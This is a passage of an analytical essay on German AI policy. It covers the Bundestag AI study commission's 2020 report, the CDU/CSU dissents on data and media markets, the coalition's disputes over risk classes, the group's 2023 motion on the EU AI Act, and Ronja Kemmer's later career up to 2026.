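The commission recommended avoiding uncontrolled filters, as far as possible, for legal judgements that depend on context. Filters could sort posts for a person to review, under the supervision of a public authority. The commission wanted to limit automatic deletion to content that must not spread in any conceivable context. It accepted that some illegal posts would stay online longer to reduce the risk of blocking legal ones. The plan also depends on how well the filters sort posts, because flagging too many would leave reviewers with the same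 impossible workload.

### The dissent on media markets

The second CDU/CSU dissent refers to the media group's recommendations on media markets. The recommendations on microtargeting and upload filters come from other chapters of the group's report, which the dissent does not name. The digital tax falls under media markets, but the summary attributes it only to the group's report as a whole, so it is unclear from the summary whether the tax was what the signatories opposed.

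Of the CDU/CSU side's five members in the media group, the politicians Kemmer and Durz signed the dissent, but the experts Filipović, Klüwer and Müller-Lietzkow did not. All four experts who signed had worked in other project groups. Filipović and Müller-Lietzkow had been willing to join their side's dissent on data, so they did not object to dissenting as such. They may have supported the text they had helped to write, or considered the disagreement too small for a formal objection.

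A digital tax later found support within the CDU at state level. In *Medienförderung neu gestalten* (2025), the CDU-Fraktion Baden-Württemberg criticised the EU for still not having introduced the real digital tax it had planned in 2018. The group complained that platforms too often avoid tax by shifting profits and understating them. This case for a tax was broader than the commission's, which was based on AI and media diversity.

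State Minister Wolfram Weimer, the federal government's commissioner for culture and media, proposed a "platform solidarity levy". Bitkom (2025) objected to such plans because it was still unclear what the levy would be based on. It argued that a charge on online advertising, like Austria's, would also affect a wide range of German companies, since businesses from online shops to social media depend on advertising. In a printed Bundestag paper, members of parliament asked the government which platforms and business models Weimer's levy would cover. Bitkom's objection also applies to the commission's proposal, but it came five years later, so it isn't evidence of what the dissent argued.

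## How Kemmer presented the report and what she argued afterwards

The Bundestag debated the final report on 5 November 2020, and the CDU/CSU used the debate to explain its dissent on data. Nadine Schön, Stefan Sauer, Hansjörg Durz and Marc Biadacz spoke for the CDU/CSU. Kemmer did not take part. According to the minutes of the sitting, *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020), Daniela Kolbe sent Kemmer greetings and told the chamber that Kemmer had just gone on maternity leave.

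Kemmer herself had appeared in public for the report on 28 September. She shared her closing round with Mario Brandenburg of the FDP and Petra Sitte of Die Linke, and a photograph from the Bundestag (2020) shows the three of them with the moderator. No text of what she said has turned up, nor has a press release or interview from that autumn in which she comments on the report. The public case for the CDU/CSU's position therefore comes from her colleagues. All four speakers had signed the same two dissents as Kemmer, but she did not necessarily share their arguments.

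Schön also announced that the chairman of the CDU/CSU group had made Kemmer its AI commissioner. She took the appointment as a sign that the group would keep working on AI after the commission ended.

### The reasons for the dissent on data

Schön told the chamber that the CDU/CSU wanted to move "away from data minimisation towards data care", with data pools and data trustees that would make it possible to build AI systems. She said this would protect people's personal rights and meet the economic and social need for AI, and that the group had argued for this approach in its dissent.

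She did not define data care, but it presumably means that an organisation may collect more data if it handles them responsibly. Under data minimisation, for example, the operator of an app that predicts train delays should store only the journey data that the prediction needs. Under data care, the operator might also keep data that could be useful for a later system, provided it secured them well and controlled who could see them. The drawback is that if security failed, someone could steal the extra data.

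Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD objected in the same debate. She said she had read some of the dissents "with considerable astonishment" because they proposed removing purpose limitation or data minimisation, two principles of the GDPR. She argued that the GDPR protects people, not data, and that its standards had won recognition around the world. She did not say whose dissents she meant. Her remark about data minimisation fits what Schön had said no more than an hour earlier, but Schön had not mentioned purpose limitation.

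Read alongside the debate, the CDU/CSU dissent looks closer to the position of Bitkom, which had also wanted to replace data minimisation as the guiding idea. The SPD, the CDU/CSU's coalition partner, was content with the majority text, which kept the GDPR's principles and recommended clearer guidance on how to apply them, but the CDU/CSU wanted a different principle.

### Coalition partners divided over risk classes

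In the debate, the CDU/CSU was plainly more sceptical of risk classes than its coalition partner. The coalition groups' joint motion of September 2020 had not made clear which of them was more sceptical. Schön called for regulation based on the specific context in which someone uses an AI system, without fine distinctions between risk classes. Sauer warned that too many rules would weaken competitiveness and innovation.

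Korkmaz-Emre wanted several levels of regulation based on the specific risk, and said the SPD had entered its own dissent calling for this. Nobody, she argued, would want to regulate Instagram photo filters and autonomous weapons in the same way. She also warned against hasty rules. She said lawmakers should use evidence to approach the right level step by step, and therefore needed operators to disclose where they used such systems. René Röspel, the SPD's lead spokesperson, based his case for graded risk management on the precautionary principle, under which the state may act against a serious danger before science has fully established it.

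The two sides were closer than they sounded, because both focused on how a system is used rather than on its technology. They disagreed on whether lawmakers should set a general scale for authorities to apply to each use. Without such a scale, lawmakers can take more account of circumstances, but they have to write rules sector by sector.

Brandenburg, by contrast, opposed regulating AI in advance, and gave this as an example of a point on which the FDP had dissented. He said Germany was behind in many areas of AI and was acting like the last runner in a race who demands a speed limit for the others. The SPD and the FDP dissented on this subject from opposite sides, so the adopted text was probably a compromise that satisfied neither.

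### Did the commission change anything?

Schön opened with the survey that showed growing optimism about AI. She said it would be presumptuous to credit the commission alone, but she thought parliament's work on AI had greatly influenced how people saw it. Complaints from three opposition speakers give reason to doubt this. Sitte complained that the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half, until there were results to show. Anna Christmann of the Greens also thought the online consultation had come far too late, and Brandenburg wished there had been more participation. A commission that worked largely out of public view is unlikely to have changed opinion much in its first eighteen months.

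Durz offered more concrete evidence of the report's influence, saying that the coalition was already acting on two of its recommendations. It wanted to add a research clause to the law on illegal posts in social networks, so that researchers could get data from the platforms, and it was reforming competition law to limit the power of large technology companies. He hoped the competition reform would be finished by Christmas. But the report was only eight days old, so work on that reform must have begun before it appeared. The reform shows that the coalition and the commission wanted similar things, not that the report led to the reform.

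The CDU/CSU speakers spent a surprising amount of time on Die Linke's abstention. Durz called it incomprehensible after two years of joint work, and Biadacz would have preferred a yes or a no. Members of Die Linke called out that they were entitled to their own opinion. Sauer said the commission had lost both Die Linke and the AfD along the way and blamed them for much of the more than 90 pages of dissents. This was partly unfair to the AfD, whose speaker Peter Felser said his group had voted for the report, although he called it the lowest common denominator. The CDU/CSU had also written dissents.

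Brandenburg put the number of recommendations at over 230. Kolbe asked parliament to read the report and implement it quickly. But no group had tabled a motion, so the Bundestag took note of the report without voting on any of its recommendations.

### How the SPD and the unions read the result

Röspel judged the report mainly by what it would do for employees. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), a press release issued on the day of the handover, he said that the added value of AI had to be social. He named four recommendations that his group had been able to secure:

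- more research into how AI affects the labour market,
- a public and political discussion about the future of social security,
- a stronger say for employees in their companies,
- more research into how people and machines work together.

Two of these are calls for research and one is a call for discussion. Only the third would shift power within a company, and employers would have had most reason to resist it. He expected AI to take over dangerous, heavy and repetitive work. He also hoped the commission had made the debate more factual, because many people were afraid of the technology.

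The individual demands in Schröder's scorecard of 21 union demands follow a similar pattern. The partly met ones were a fair distribution of work, stronger social insurance with contributions from platform operators, a legal right to lifelong training, and a separate data protection law for employees. The last three would need new legislation, and the unmet demand for state-funded part-time training would also need public money. The demands he counted as fully met include that machines must never give people orders and that AI must create more jobs than it destroys, although a commission can only endorse the jobs aim, not bring it about.

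His full mark for the ban on autonomous weapons is also questionable. Sitte told the Bundestag that the commission had chosen a vague word, *Ächtung* (outlawing or condemnation), which is customary in international negotiations. Die Linke wanted the government to demand an immediate ban and begin negotiations from that position.

Schröder and Röspel compiled their extracts partly so that trade unionists could quote them when lobbying lawmakers. This helps to explain the generous assessment of the report, since a union gains more from a report it can cite in support than from one it has dismissed. Neither of them treated the report as a CDU/CSU document, and Schön called its 800 pages a good basis for future policy.

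### The CDU/CSU and the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and by summer 2023 it was negotiating the final text with the European Parliament and the EU's member states. The CDU/CSU was now in opposition to a coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP. On 4 July 2023 it tabled a motion on the negotiations, *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (CDU/CSU-Fraktion, 2023). Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt signed it on behalf of the group, and Kemmer's name does not appear. She was the group's rapporteur on AI in the digital committee, so she may well have worked on the motion, but it is evidence of the group's position rather than her personal views.

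The group accused the government of weakening Germany's position through internal quarrels. Two ministries shared formal responsibility for the Act while a third negotiated in Brussels. The group had tabled an earlier motion in September 2022, and some of its members had twice written to the digital minister, Volker Wissing, with proposals.

Much of the 2023 motion deals with changes that the European Parliament had just made to the draft. The table shows some of the group's demands and the reasons it gave.

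| Provision | What the CDU/CSU wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm as a ground for high-risk status | Delete it | Almost every application could end up as high-risk |
| Targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use | Delete it | Companies need room for new ways of recruiting, including from abroad |
| Mandatory assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Delete it, or at least make it simpler | The Act already protects these rights, and the new demands go far beyond existing standards |
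| Copyright duties for foundation models | Delete them | They belong in the EU's copyright directive |
| Documentation duties for foundation models | Limit them to very large developers | Companies that buy the models need the information to meet their own duties |
| Logging of energy use | Reduce it to what is necessary and realistic | Energy use makes sense only for the whole system |

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They became a political subject only after the study commission had written its report. The CDU/CSU now saw the greatest potential of AI in these models. It worried that 73 per cent of them came from the United States and 15 per cent from China, an old concern about dependence that now applied to a new technology.

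Otherwise the group kept to its 2020 position. It praised the European Parliament for moving towards general principles that would apply differently in each sector, and wanted existing rules, such as those on medical devices, to count wherever possible. Like the study commission, it centred its definition of AI on machine learning, so that ordinary software would not fall under the Act. It still wanted test spaces with fewer obstacles to the use of data.

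The CDU/CSU group had changed its attitude to risk classes. In 2020 Schön had argued against sorting AI systems finely by risk. In 2023 the group accepted a high-risk category and defended the "risk-based basic logic" of the Act against the Parliament's additions. By then the European Commission had built its proposal around risk classes, so the sensible course for a sceptic was to keep the high-risk class small. The group took this approach to schools too. It wanted strict rules only for systems that decide who gets a place, and none of the high-risk duties for software that helps pupils learn.

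On personal data, the group went further than the study commission and stayed close to its own dissent. It wanted the EU AI Act to include a *lex specialis*, a special rule that takes precedence over the general one, to make it easier to use personal data for developing AI. The rule would be linked to the GDPR's article on when processing is lawful. The codes of conduct and certification that the commission had proposed could not have created a right to use data in this way.

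The proposed deletion of the fundamental rights assessment is harder to reconcile with the 2020 report. The study commission wanted public bodies to check regularly whether their AI systems discriminate in sensitive fields such as social benefits. The group had a fair point about duplication, and it objected in particular to a six-week public consultation. But an assessment before use could catch a problem that a regular check would find only after people had lost money. As a fallback, the group proposed aligning the assessment with the one the GDPR already requires for risky data processing.

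The motion also calls on the government to support computing infrastructure for AI, but only within the available budget. The coalition groups had set a similar limit in September 2020.

### Kemmer's later offices and the German law

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. After the federal election of February 2025, Kemmer helped negotiate the digital chapter of the coalition agreement between the CDU/CSU and the SPD, and then became deputy chair of the CDU/CSU group, responsible for research, digital policy and the modernisation of the state. On 13 November 2025 she spoke in the Bundestag on the Hightech Agenda, the government's programme for research and technology. No text of that speech has turned up either, so it cannot show whether she still held to the recommendations of 2020.

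In spring 2026 Kemmer co-chaired the working group on digitisation in the coalition talks between the Greens and the CDU in Baden-Württemberg. She left the Bundestag on 21 May and became the state's chief information officer under the interior minister, Manuel Hagel of the CDU. Her new work is probably closer to the 2020 report's parts on AI in public offices than to those on start-ups or the media.

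Three weeks later the Bundestag was due to vote on the German law applying the EU AI Act, but Kemmer no longer had a vote. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, announced the debate on the government's bill (Drucksache 21/4594) for 11 June. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so such a law mainly has to specify who enforces the rules.

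The CDU/CSU had given two answers to that question. In 2020 the study commission wanted to leave supervision mainly to the authorities that already knew their sector, and the CDU/CSU was sceptical of a central European authority. In 2023 the group again opposed large new authorities in Brussels, but it also warned against fragmented supervision in Germany, citing data protection as a bad example. Leaving supervision to sector authorities can conflict with the aim of avoiding fragmentation. If a company sells similar software to hospitals and banks, the authorities for medical devices and for finance could interpret the same duty differently. A single authority would avoid that but might know less about either field. One possible solution is to keep the sector authorities and have another body coordinate them. How the CDU/CSU voted on the bill and which authorities the final law put in charge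 remain unconfirmed.

### The CDU's line in late 2026

Merz, by now chancellor and still chairman of the CDU, set out the party's current position at the government's Digital Summit in early November 2026. According to Kerl's (2026) summary on the CDU's website, he said that AI was capable of more and more and that its development had to follow human values. According to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz* (2026), he accepted that AI often develops faster than politicians can act, but he saw no reason to hurry regardless of the consequences and referred to the pace of human life.

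The appeal to human values is close to the idea of human-centred AI that every group supported in 2020, but the emphasis on pace is newer. In the 2020 debate Biadacz stressed tough international competition, and in 2023 the group feared that Germany and Europe would fall behind completely on foundation models.

In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) doubted that the speech would change much. Merz had spoken of an epochal change that would shift power and resources on a huge scale. But in Leisegang's view, the government then wasted the chance to discuss how society should regulate AI, and the summit was again about economic growth and the use of data.
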